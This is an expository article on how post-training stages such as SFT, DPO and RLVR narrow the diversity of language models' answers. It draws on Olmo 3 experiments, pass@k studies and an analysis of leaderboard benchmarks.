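In the Think line, nearly all of the diversity loss came at SFT. In the Instruct line, DPO also caused a large share. On average, SFT still removed more diversity than DPO in both lines, and DPO caused the larger drop on only 6 of the 15 tasks in the Instruct line. Karouzos and colleagues nevertheless describe the sharpest drop as shifting from SFT in the Think line to DPO in the Instruct line.

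| Task | Think, SFT | Think, DPO | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | −60 | −8 | −9 | −63 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | −70 | −8 | −20 | −53 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −66 | −13 | −8 | −48 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | −56 | −6 | −49 | −9 |
| PRISM (contested topics) | −75 | −3 | −65 | −11 |
| HumanEval (programming) | −73 | −7 | −73 | −4 |

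On the top three tasks, the Instruct line kept most of its diversity after SFT on the broader data, then lost it during DPO. On the bottom three, it had already lost about half or more after SFT, much like the Think line. The bottom three include stories and contested topics, where users have the most reason to want variety.

### Why two teachers might narrow a model

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the pattern to who wrote the training answers. If two similar teachers wrote all of them, the model learns to put most of its probability on the few approaches those teachers use most. DPO then tends to concentrate probability further on answers that are already likely. It reduces unusual answers more in a model trained on broader SFT data, because narrow SFT has already left few of them.

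Part of this is arithmetic, since a model with 38% of its diversity left cannot lose as much as one with 62%. But DPO also removed a smaller share of the remaining diversity in the Think line, about a tenth, compared with more than a third in the Instruct line. The researchers suggest that the preferred and rejected answers were both close to what the Think model would already write, so DPO had little to change. They did not test this, and it is not obviously true, since other models wrote the answers in much of Olmo 3's DPO data.

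The best evidence for their account comes from the Instruct line, which had an unusual starting point, the Think model after SFT. That model had kept 38% of the base model's diversity. When Ai2 trained it again on the Instruct data, the figure rose to 62%. SFT can therefore increase the diversity of a model's answers as well as reduce it, depending on the data. But the two datasets differ in the tasks they cover and in whether they contain reasoning, as well as in the number of teachers, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

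Karouzos and colleagues checked whether reasoning before answering caused the loss of diversity. They inserted an empty reasoning section so that the Think models had to answer at once, and report that diversity did not recover. This holds for most tasks but not for summaries. On Reddit posts, the finished Think model's diversity score rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and on news articles it rose from 0.091 to 0.220. The summaries also became much worse. A judge model preferred the Think model's news summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning but 50% without it, so some of the recovered diversity may be poor writing.

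The amount of SFT also matters, because too much can remove a lot of a model's variety while barely improving its score. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares checkpoints of a model after moderate and excessive SFT on mathematics. The extra training cut the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities from 0.184 to 0.024. The share of problems solved in a single attempt rose only from 15.2% to 15.8%, and the share solved at least once in several attempts fell from 30.5% to 27.0%.

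*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the model neglecting patterns that are rare in the SFT data and forgetting some of what it learned in pretraining. Broader SFT data could leave fewer patterns rare, but it would not necessarily prevent forgetting.

### Experiments that change the data

A stronger test keeps the training method fixed and changes only the answers. Earlier in 2026, the same three researchers came close to this in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to summarise Reddit posts, then tested it on news articles. They trained some versions on human summaries and preferences. For others, a larger teacher model wrote new summaries of news articles, and the researchers marked these as better than the human ones.

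With human data, semantic diversity was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit summaries and 0.24 after DPO. With the teacher's summaries, it was only 0.07 to 0.08 after DPO and similar methods. The topic had changed as well as the author, but the change of topic probably explains only part of the gap, since SFT on human summaries of both posts and articles gave 0.31.

The researchers also identified a template that the model had copied from its teacher. It opened with "The article discusses" and went on to what the author argued or advised. About 10% of the model's summaries followed it, compared with 10.5% of the teacher's and about 0.2% of those written by people.

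The same experiments show that the training method matters. The fall in variety from 0.46 to 0.24 happened with human data, so DPO can narrow a model's output without a teacher. Two forms of reinforcement learning, which train the model on its own answers, kept variety at 0.22 and 0.25 even with the teacher's data. The teacher's data reduced the DPO model's variety but raised its score, as the judge preferred its news summaries to human ones 78.5% of the time after training on the teacher's summaries, compared with 58.1% after training on the Reddit data.

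Another experiment was more encouraging for developers who want both varied output and high benchmark scores. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) trained models on the same number of puzzle solutions from either one teacher or as many as twelve, then gave them identical reinforcement learning. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using twelve teachers raised the share of new puzzles solved at least once in 64 attempts by about 18 percentage points. When the reinforcement learning used mathematics problems instead, varied data also raised single-attempt accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark, from 34% to 65% in one comparison.

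Using twelve teachers may help simply because some of them are better, so Zhang and colleagues also had a single model write all the candidate solutions, then chose either a varied set or a similar set from them. A program sorted the solutions by their sequence of reasoning steps. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on the varied set still scored 3.4 to 6.2 points higher across ten mathematics benchmarks, measured over eight attempts. This suggests that the number of teachers matters less than how much their solutions differ.

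Their explanation concerns how reinforcement learning works. The model attempts each problem several times, and training favours the attempts that did better than the rest. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, there is nothing to learn from the comparison. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p*, the chance that *G* attempts give mixed results is

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

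With eight attempts, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is about 8% if the model solves the problem 1% of the time and 57% if it solves it 10% of the time. So data that helps a model solve problems even occasionally makes many more of them useful for training. However, the direct evidence is thin. Before reinforcement learning, an Olmo 3 model trained on varied solutions gave mixed results on 35 of 64 problems, compared with 30 for one trained on similar solutions.

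Zhang and colleagues counted how many problems a model can solve, not how much its answers to one problem vary in meaning. A model can solve more problems and still be predictable enough to beat easily at rock-paper-scissors. Their results do show that a developer can get good scores without choosing narrow SFT data.

### Which stage earlier studies blamed

Studies of different recipes disagree about which stage causes the loss, as we would expect if each stage's effect depends on the data before it. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, pointed to RLHF. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs. GPT-4 judged the RLHF summaries better than those from SFT alone, including on news articles unlike the training data. But the RLHF summaries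 of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT ones. A third measure, which checks whether texts contradict each other, showed no meaningful difference.

Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. To test whether using a reward model was enough to cause this, Kirk and colleagues had the SFT model write 16 summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest reward. These summaries were at least as varied across posts, in wording and meaning, as ordinary SFT summaries, so the cause seems to be how RLHF changes the model. A stronger penalty for moving away from the SFT model made the summaries worse and reduced their diversity further.

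The study compares RLHF with SFT but not with the base model, so it cannot show how much diversity SFT had already removed. It also found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF when the models followed general instructions. Kirk and colleagues suspected that their measures work badly on longer answers, but the training data may also explain the result. The summarisation model learned from about 120,000 posts with summaries by Reddit users, while the instruction model learned from the answers of one OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. If training on one model's answers had already reduced the instruction model's diversity, RLHF would have had little left to remove, as in the Think line.

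Two other studies also point to preference training. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) tested the first OLMo model and OLMo 2 on story writing across their training stages and found the largest loss at DPO. *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, from researchers at the Kempner Institute, tested whether models could imitate the variety of ideas in a human population. Models trained on human or AI preferences showed less conceptual diversity than base models or models that had only been instruction-tuned, though no model matched people.

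Peeperkorn and colleagues' result contrasts with the one for Olmo 3 on the same kind of task. In Olmo 3, SFT removed about half of the story diversity in both supervised lines, and DPO removed less than a tenth. The studies used different measures, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, the stage that removed the most diversity seems to have changed between generations of one developer's models, which is hard to explain if DPO is always the main cause.

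*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of diversity on reasoning tasks to SFT. As SFT continued, models solved more problems in one attempt but fewer when given many attempts, because they concentrated probability on a single line of reasoning and a single answer. Later reinforcement learning did not reverse this. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of solutions used for SFT affects how severe the loss becomes.

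The answer can also depend on what researchers count as diversity. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) distinguished the spread of a model's next-token probabilities from the variety of its complete answers. They found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently, so even within one recipe, the loss may not come from a single stage.

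### Similar end points and the price of diversity

One of the Olmo 3 results casts doubt on the view that the data cause the loss, because both supervised lines ended with nearly the same low diversity. Average semantic diversity fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the Think line and 0.11 in the Instruct line. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when and how sharply diversity falls, but not where it ends up. They advise developers to use more teachers, but say that raising the final level probably requires a different training method. However, two lines are too few to establish that diversity falls to the same level whatever the data, especially when one line starts from a checkpoint of the other and the two largely share their DPO prompts and reinforcement learning.

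The drop also tended to come at whichever stage improved the answers. The table shows this for news summaries, with algebra problems for comparison.

| Model | News summaries preferred to reference | Diversity | Algebra problems correct | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 47.7% | 0.279 | 50.0% | 0.146 |
| Think after SFT | 97.2% | 0.083 | 76.4% | 0.054 |
| Instruct after SFT | 20.0% | 0.223 | 56.2% | 0.132 |
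| Instruct after DPO | 95.4% | 0.075 | 51.4% | 0.071 |
| Instruct, finished | 95.4% | 0.072 | 70.8% | 0.057 |

The Instruct model's news summaries were still varied after SFT, but they were bad. DPO made them good but similar in one step, as SFT had done in the Think line. This looks more like a trade-off than a flaw in one dataset. In algebra, however, DPO nearly halved the diversity of the answers while accuracy fell. That loss brought no immediate benefit, and a better recipe might have avoided it.

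The other difficulty is that RL-Zero barely improved most of the models it trained. They kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but a training method that changes little will also preserve diversity. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the RL-Zero models solved between 49.8% and 61.0% of problems in one attempt. The base model solved 56%, the finished Instruct model 80% and the finished Think model 93%. A judge model preferred the RL-Zero models' stories to the base model's only about half the time, but preferred those from the two supervised lines more than 97% of the time.

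Some RL-Zero models were exceptions on the skills they practised. The model rewarded for following instructions raised its score on IFEval, a test of that skill, from 44.7% to 59.7%, and the diversity of its answers there rose from 0.349 to 0.397. A model trained longer on code went from 1.6% to 66.5% on HumanEval without losing diversity, though the base model's score is so low that much of the gain may come from learning the expected format. So a score can rise without a loss of variety, at least up to a point. The finished Instruct model reached 82.1% on IFEval with a diversity of 0.154, and no RL-Zero model came near that score. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models got at least 39% of the problems wrong, so some of the variety they preserved was among wrong answers.

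## The view that much of the lost variety was error

Some of the variety in a base model's output is error. If a model answers a question correctly eight times out of 16 and gives eight different wrong answers, training it to be right every time makes its answers both more alike and better. Researchers who take this view accept that aligned models repeat themselves more, but they argue that the usual measures count mistakes and irrelevant text as variety. When only good answers are counted, they say, the loss looks much smaller or even turns into a gain.

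### One long answer in place of several short ones

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) tested this on questions with more than one reasonable answer. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with Meta's aligned chat version on 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended ones, such as who was the greatest woman in history. Each model answered every question five times. They measured similarity as the share of word stems that two answers had in common, and used GPT-4 to rate helpfulness from 1 to 5.

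| | Controversial, base | Controversial, chat | Open-ended, base | Open-ended, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between answers | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Average length | 37 | 412 | 149 | 552 |
| Helpfulness | 2.21 | 4.78 | 3.08 | 4.94 |

The chat model's answers were more alike than the base model's, but on the controversial topics they were also eleven times as long. Lake and colleagues suspected that one long chat answer contained what the base model spread over several short ones. They had GPT-4 rate how fully a chat answer covered the content of each base answer. Base answers with content missing from the chat answer were usually unhelpful, and the content of the helpful ones was mostly in the chat answer too.

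Lake and colleagues also sorted the answers to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly took one side, while the chat model mostly presented both and did so more consistently across attempts. The researchers describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, where different views appear in different answers, to Overton pluralism, where one answer sets out the range of reasonable views.

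A second experiment suggests that the base model could already produce answers like the chat model's. Lake and colleagues gave the base model three worked examples and a summary of the chat model's answer, then kept whichever of its five attempts was closest to that answer. On the open-ended questions, the closest attempt had a similarity of 0.33 to the chat answer, compared with an average of 0.34 between two chat answers. But the summary contained much of the answer's content, and comparing the best of five attempts with an average favours the base model.

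The coverage results depend heavily on GPT-4's judgement. GPT-4 is an aligned model, and if it tends to rate unusual answers as unhelpful, the same pattern would appear even where the chat model had dropped something of value. Lake and colleagues also measured coverage by shared words, but short answers would score low on this measure whatever their content. The words a short answer shares with a long one can make up only a small fraction of their combined vocabulary, even if the long answer contains every word of the short one. The study covers two sets of English questions and no model above 7 billion parameters.

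### Counting only programs that run

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, avoided needing a judge by having models write computer programs. They took 108 programming-competition problems and kept only the description of each problem's input. A model could then write any function that accepted, say, a list of datasets with four numbers each. They collected 32 programs per prompt and ran them on a set of test inputs. A program counted as valid if it returned a result every time without an error, and two valid programs counted as the same if all their results matched.

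The measure, which they call effective semantic diversity, is the average difference over all pairs of programs:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(g_i, g_j)$$

Here *K* is the number of programs. The difference *d* is 0 if both programs fail or if both run and give the same results, and 1 otherwise.

Shypula and colleagues compared base, SFT and preference-tuned (DPO or reinforcement learning) versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, including Tulu models, at two sizes each. The table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations, where a difference beyond 0.8 counts as large. The middle column is based on embeddings, regardless of whether the programs work.

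| Change | Embedding diversity | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Base to SFT | −0.42 | +1.36 |
| Base to preference-tuned | −2.29 | +1.29 |
| SFT to preference-tuned | −1.86 | +0.77 |
| SFT to preference-tuned, valid programs only | −1.39 | −1.31 |

Post-training reduced diversity on the ordinary measure but raised it on the new one, effective diversity. The gain over SFT came mainly from reinforcement learning, since DPO alone made no statistically significant difference. Shypula and colleagues found a similar gain in effective diversity for stories, using a language model to judge quality.

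The last row of the table shows that, among programs that ran, the preference-tuned models wrote more duplicates than the SFT models. But many more of their programs ran, so someone who wants a varied set of working programs from a fixed number of attempts is still better off with a preference-tuned model.

The formula also gives some credit for failure, because it counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model that writes the same working program 16 times and 16 programs that crash scores 0.52, the same as a model that writes two different working programs 16 times each. If all 32 programs worked and were the same, the score would be 0. These mixed pairs are most common when about half of a model's programs run, so the flaw could favour either side of a comparison. The bar for quality is also low, since a program only has to return something.

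### Separating errors from real narrowing

Neither study shows how much of the lost diversity was error. Karouzos and colleagues estimated this for the Olmo 3 models on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured diversity twice for each question, once over all 16 answers (*D*<sub>a</sub>) and once over the correct ones only (*D*<sub>c</sub>). Errors cannot explain a fall in the second measure, so the share of the loss that is real narrowing is

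$$\text{share} = \frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{aligned}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{aligned}}}$$

Suppose a base model answers one algebra problem 16 times. Four answers are correct and use factoring, four are correct and use the quadratic formula, and eight are wrong in eight different ways. For simplicity, let two answers differ by 0 if they use the same method and by 1 otherwise. Of the 120 pairs of answers, 12 match, so *D*<sub>a</sub> is 108/120, or 0.90. The eight correct answers make 28 pairs, of which the same 12 match, so *D*<sub>c</sub> is 16/28, or 0.57.

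The aligned model gets all 16 right, 12 by factoring and four with the formula. Of the 120 pairs, 72 match, so both measures equal 0.40. Overall diversity has fallen by 0.50 and diversity among correct answers by 0.17. About a third of the overall loss is real narrowing, since the model now uses the quadratic formula less often, and the other two thirds comes from eliminating eight mistakes.

The actual study uses distances between embeddings instead of zeros and ones. These are its scores for the base model and the finished Instruct model, and the share calculated from them.

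| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct | Real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
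| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's text gives lower figures for real narrowing: 83.4% for IFEval, 57 to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. The difference matters most for MBPP, where it determines whether most of the loss was error. In the table above, 38% is the share due to errors, so the two shares may be reversed in the text. The Think model's scores also support the higher figure, with 65% real narrowing on MBPP and 95% on IFEval. In a separate comparison of how correct MBPP programs are built, the score fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think, which suggests that much of the narrowing was real.

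HumanEval is the only task where errors explain nearly all the loss, but it has the weakest data. The base model solved 1.6% of the 164 problems on a single attempt and 14%, or about 23, at least once in 16 attempts. The Instruct model solved nearly all 164 at least once. Diversity among correct answers can only be measured on problems with at least two correct answers, so the base model's score comes from even fewer problems, probably the easiest. The other tasks have a milder version of this weakness, because the base model's correct answers come disproportionately from questions that are easy for it.

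On these figures, error accounts for a substantial part of the loss on mathematics and code, but usually not most of it. It accounts for very little on IFEval, where many different answers can satisfy the instructions. But mathematics had little variety to lose, and few people asking for help with a school problem would miss what was lost. The base model's correct GSM8K answers amounted to an estimated 1.7 effectively distinct answers, compared with 1.3 for the Think model.

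### What repetition costs in majority voting

The lost variety may still have been useful to people who run a model many times on one problem. In majority voting, a program collects several answers to a question and returns the most common one. Voting helps when the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, but it does nothing when the model always gives the same answer.

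Two models with the same accuracy can gain very different amounts from majority voting. If a model gets the same 60% of questions right on every attempt and the rest wrong, voting leaves its accuracy at 60%. Suppose another model has a 60% chance of being right on every question, independently on each attempt. With 15 votes, the right answer wins a majority 79% of the time, so the model's accuracy rises by 19 points without any further training.

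On GSM8K, Karouzos and colleagues found that voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by only 0.4. This comparison exaggerates the harm from repetition, because the Think model already solved 93% of the problems on one attempt and could have gained at most 7 points. With 16 votes, the base model reached 80.4%, still well below the Think model's accuracy with one answer.

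A fairer comparison uses two models with the same accuracy before voting. On MATH-Algebra, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both solved about 49% of problems. Voting added 15 points for the first and 7 for the second, whose correct answers were only about half as diverse. This is good evidence that repetition makes voting less useful, though the Think model's training had not prepared it to work without reasoning. But variety doesn't always help. On TruthfulQA, where the questions invite common misconceptions, voting lowered the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 8.6%, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

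### Whether base models can solve more problems

Voting depends on which answer is most common. Pass@k asks for less: it is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, measures what a model can achieve when something else, such as a set of tests for a program, can pick out the correct answer. If training removed only errors, pass@k should never fall.

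Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They tested mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

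Training can make a model better than its base model on a single attempt but worse over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero. On a single attempt, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 6%. With 128 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, which the trained model will never solve. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in their data, where more problems had success rates near 100% after training and more had a rate of zero.

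They ruled out some simple explanations. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's closed only part of the gap. To see whether the base model was guessing, they read its solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. At least one solution had sound reasoning for 24 of them, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model.

Sixteen attempts are usually too few to show the effect. In Olmo 3, the base model solved 75.6% of the algebra problems within 16 attempts, and the finished Think and Instruct models solved 78.8% and 81.2%. These two models had also learned from other models' answers. Yue and colleagues found that this kind of training, unlike RLVR, can raise pass@k at every number of attempts, as it did by a wide margin for a Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. SFT on teachers' solutions also removed most of the Think line's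 diversity. So a model's answers to each problem can become more alike while the number of problems it can solve grows.

### The dispute over pass@k in 2026

One objection is that pass@k gives base models credit for wrong reasoning that happens to end in the right number. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting a solution only if a second model also approves its reasoning. Its researchers read many solutions from the base model Qwen2.5-32B and found that it often reached correct answers through flawed steps. This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding, which required only one sound solution per problem. But Yue and colleagues read solutions to only a few dozen problems, so lucky guesses may still explain part of the base models' lead in mathematics, though hardly in programming, where a program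 has to pass a set of tests.

Another objection is that a falling overall score can hide real gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that a fair number of the problems a base model had failed to solve became solvable during training. It also found that overall pass@256 can fall because the model overtrains on problems it already solves. Training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images never solved the harder mazes, even in 512 attempts, but after RLVR it solved about 10% of two-turn mazes.

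Results from the second half of 2026 still differ, but most indicate that RLVR mainly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, although the researchers also found a modest gain in reasoning after longer training. *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs* (Noukhovitch, 2026) tracked 30 competition problems during the training of an Olmo 3.1 model. Nearly all the improvement came on problems the model could already solve sometimes, and most of the problems it had failed 32 times remained unsolved.

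Studies agree less on whether the range of solvable problems shrinks. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) found that it grew slightly in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, whose pass@256 on GSM8K rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B's pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, which would be a difference of one problem on a 30-question test.

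The starting point may explain some of the disagreement. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to the same partly trained base model, with and without supervised fine-tuning first. Accuracy on a single attempt rose in both cases, but pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, fell slightly with fine-tuning and rose without it. The length of training may matter too. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training favours solutions the model already prefers, which can narrow its range, while prolonged training can widen it again.

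Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's limits as the set of problems it could solve at least once with unlimited attempts. But as Yue and colleagues point out, even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, so the measure is useful only with a finite number of attempts. Within the numbers of attempts that researchers have tested, some RLVR recipes make a model stop finding correct solutions that it used to find, which means that the variety it lost was not all error. Other recipes do not have this effect.

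### Choices with no wrong answer

A quality filter removes bad answers one at a time. That approach makes sense for a mathematics problem or a program, but it cannot detect a failure to choose randomly. If someone asks for a random whole number from 0 to 10, all eleven numbers are valid, so a model that keeps choosing 7 never gives a wrong answer, and its failure is visible only across many answers.

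The two quality-adjusted measures confirm this. If every answer is valid, Shypula and colleagues' formula reduces to the share of pairs that differ. Over a large number of draws, that share is about 0.91 if a model chooses every number equally often, and 0.50 if it chooses 7 in 70% of cases and each other number in 3%. Karouzos and colleagues separate the loss by comparing diversity among all answers with diversity among correct answers. Here the two would be equal, so all of the loss would count as real narrowing.

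West and Potts counted only usable numbers, so irrelevant text cannot explain the gap they found between base and aligned models.

Putting several possibilities into one answer, as Lake and colleagues' chat model did, does not help here either. An essay can usefully present both sides of an argument, but a player in hide-and-seek has to pick one hiding place. The reason a player is hard to predict also doesn't matter to the seeker, who still has to guess even if a base model varies its moves only because it never settles on a best one.

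## What a correlation between benchmarks and a few tasks can show

To argue that improving models' benchmark scores makes them more predictable, researchers have to compare those scores with results on tasks that call for unpredictability. A figure by West and Potts plots results on the random-number task and the games against scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. The aligned models score higher on the leaderboard and do worse on the tasks, but West and Potts give no correlation coefficient. That coefficient, *r*, is 1 when the points on a plot lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 when the two sets of scores have no straight-line relationship.

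The choice of measure affects how strong the pattern looks. For random numbers, the figure uses the number of repeats in each ten-number sequence, and the base models do better on this measure at both sizes. The pattern would have looked weaker if the figure had used how evenly the numbers appeared, because the larger Tulu models did better than their base model on that measure.

### Evidence for three kinds of trade-off

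An association, a common cause and a limit each need different evidence. Researchers can establish an association by testing a large number of models, as long as how they pick the models doesn't depend on the scores. They could then use a new model's benchmark score to estimate how predictable the model would be. But an association doesn't show what would have happened if the developer had trained the model differently.

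The claim that training is a common cause of higher benchmark scores and greater predictability has to be tested with training experiments. Researchers post-train a base model and check whether its benchmark scores rise while it becomes more predictable. Repeating this with other base models shows whether the result is general, and changing one part of the training recipe at a time shows which part is responsible. Even if training has both effects, scores and predictability may be uncorrelated across models, because other differences between the models can hide the relationship.

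The claim that no model can combine high benchmark scores with unpredictability covers every training method, including those nobody has tried, so no collection of existing models can establish it. Establishing it would take either a mathematical argument, like the one Li and colleagues attempted, or repeated failure by people trying to build a model with both. One model with both would refute the claim, at least for models of that size.

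### What the leaderboard average measures

The leaderboard averages six tests. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. BBH contains reasoning puzzles, MATH Level 5 hard competition problems, and GPQA graduate-level science questions. MuSR has questions about long stories such as murder mysteries, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge with ten options per question. Hugging Face counts a MATH answer only if it exactly matches the correct one. In the four multiple-choice tests, the software compares the probabilities the model gives to the options, so the model doesn't write an answer.

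Hugging Face also rescales the multiple-choice scores so that random guessing gets zero. An accuracy of 46.7% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would get 10%, becomes a score of 40.7.

Two models can reach the same average in very different ways. The table compares the smaller finished Tulu model with a base model from Yi-1.5, a line from the Chinese company 01.AI. The Tulu scores come from Ai2's documentation page for the model, *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B*, and the Yi scores come from Hugging Face.

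| Test | Tulu-Full, 8 billion | Yi-1.5 base, 34 billion |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.6 | 28.4 |
| BBH | 16.9 | 42.7 |
| MATH Level 5 | 18.9 | 15.3 |
| GPQA | 6.3 | 15.4 |
| MuSR | 10.5 | 11.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 20.2 | 40.7 |
| Average | 25.9 | 25.6 |

In West and Potts's figure, these two models would have almost the same leaderboard score. But more than half of the Tulu model's total comes from IFEval, and without it the Tulu model would average 14.6 and the other model 25.1. Scores also depend on the testing method. When Ai2 let the same Tulu model reason before answering the BBH puzzles, the model got 66.0% right, though that figure includes lucky guesses.

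Hugging Face's table also includes matched pairs of base and aligned models from the Yi line. Comparing them shows which benchmarks account for the aligned models' higher averages.

| Matched pair | Change in average | Change in IFEval | Change in average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5, 34 billion | +7.7 | +32.3 | +2.8 |
| Yi-1.5, 9 billion | +7.4 | +31.1 | +2.6 |
| Yi-1.5, 6 billion | +6.0 | +25.3 | +2.2 |
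| Yi, 34 billion | +1.9 | +16.5 | −1.1 |
| Yi, 6 billion | +0.5 | +5.0 | −0.4 |

In the three Yi-1.5 pairs, IFEval accounts for about 70% of the gain and MATH for most of the rest. In the two older pairs, the average of the other five tests fell, so IFEval accounts for more than the whole gain. Some of the change may come from prompt format, since Hugging Face formatted the prompts as conversations for the aligned models and as plain text for the base models.

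Post-training and size therefore raise different parts of the average. Post-training raised the Yi-1.5 models' IFEval scores by 25 to 32 points, but it changed MMLU-Pro scores by at most 3.5 points across all five Yi pairs. The 34-billion-parameter Yi-1.5 base model scored 2 points higher than the 6-billion-parameter one on IFEval and 17 points higher on MMLU-Pro. If Llama 3.1 behaves the same way, much of the leaderboard gap between West and Potts's base and aligned models reflects whether a model has learned to follow instructions. Their finding would then be that training a model to follow instructions makes it more predictable, which is narrower than a general conflict between benchmark ability and unpredictability.

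### Six scores and about 1.7 measures

A much larger analysis of the leaderboard also separates IFEval from the other tests. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, asked how many independent things the six scores measure across 4,576 models. They used principal components, which are combinations of the scores that don't correlate with each other. The first component accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models, the second for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. If component *i* accounts for a share λ<sub>i</sub> of the variation, the effective dimensionality is

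$$ED = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Six equally important components would give an effective dimensionality of 6. If one component accounted for 75% of the variation and the other five for 5% each, it would be about 1.7. Sha and Zhao found a similar result, with the first component accounting for 75.6% of the variation and an effective dimensionality of 1.66. It ranged from 1.49 to 2.20 in the seven groups of models they checked. They treat the figure as a quick test for redundancy, not as a literal count of abilities.

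BBH and MMLU-Pro rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changes the leaderboard's effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval changes it by 0.30, the largest effect of any test. So gains on all six tests are not six separate pieces of evidence that a model is better.

The average also depends on how much weight each test gets. When Sha and Zhao drew the weights at random 10,000 times, a different model came first in 38% of cases. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH. A different weighting would move the points in West and Potts's figure, especially if it gave IFEval less weight.

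### Two base models and eight aligned ones

A pattern across ten models can come entirely from the difference between two groups. Ai2 ran the eight aligned models that West and Potts used through the same 12 tests, which cover knowledge, mathematics, programming, safety and other skills. Across these eight models, the correlation between Ai2's average and the net game score is 0.06 for hide-and-seek and −0.12 for rock-paper-scissors. So among the aligned models alone, the benchmark average is almost no help in predicting how well a model plays.

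If the two base models had scored 45 and 58 on Ai2's tests, below all the aligned models of their own size, including them would change the correlation between test scores and hide-and-seek results from 0.06 to −0.59. Those two scores are invented, but the base models' hide-and-seek results are real, and the aligned models' results would stay the same.

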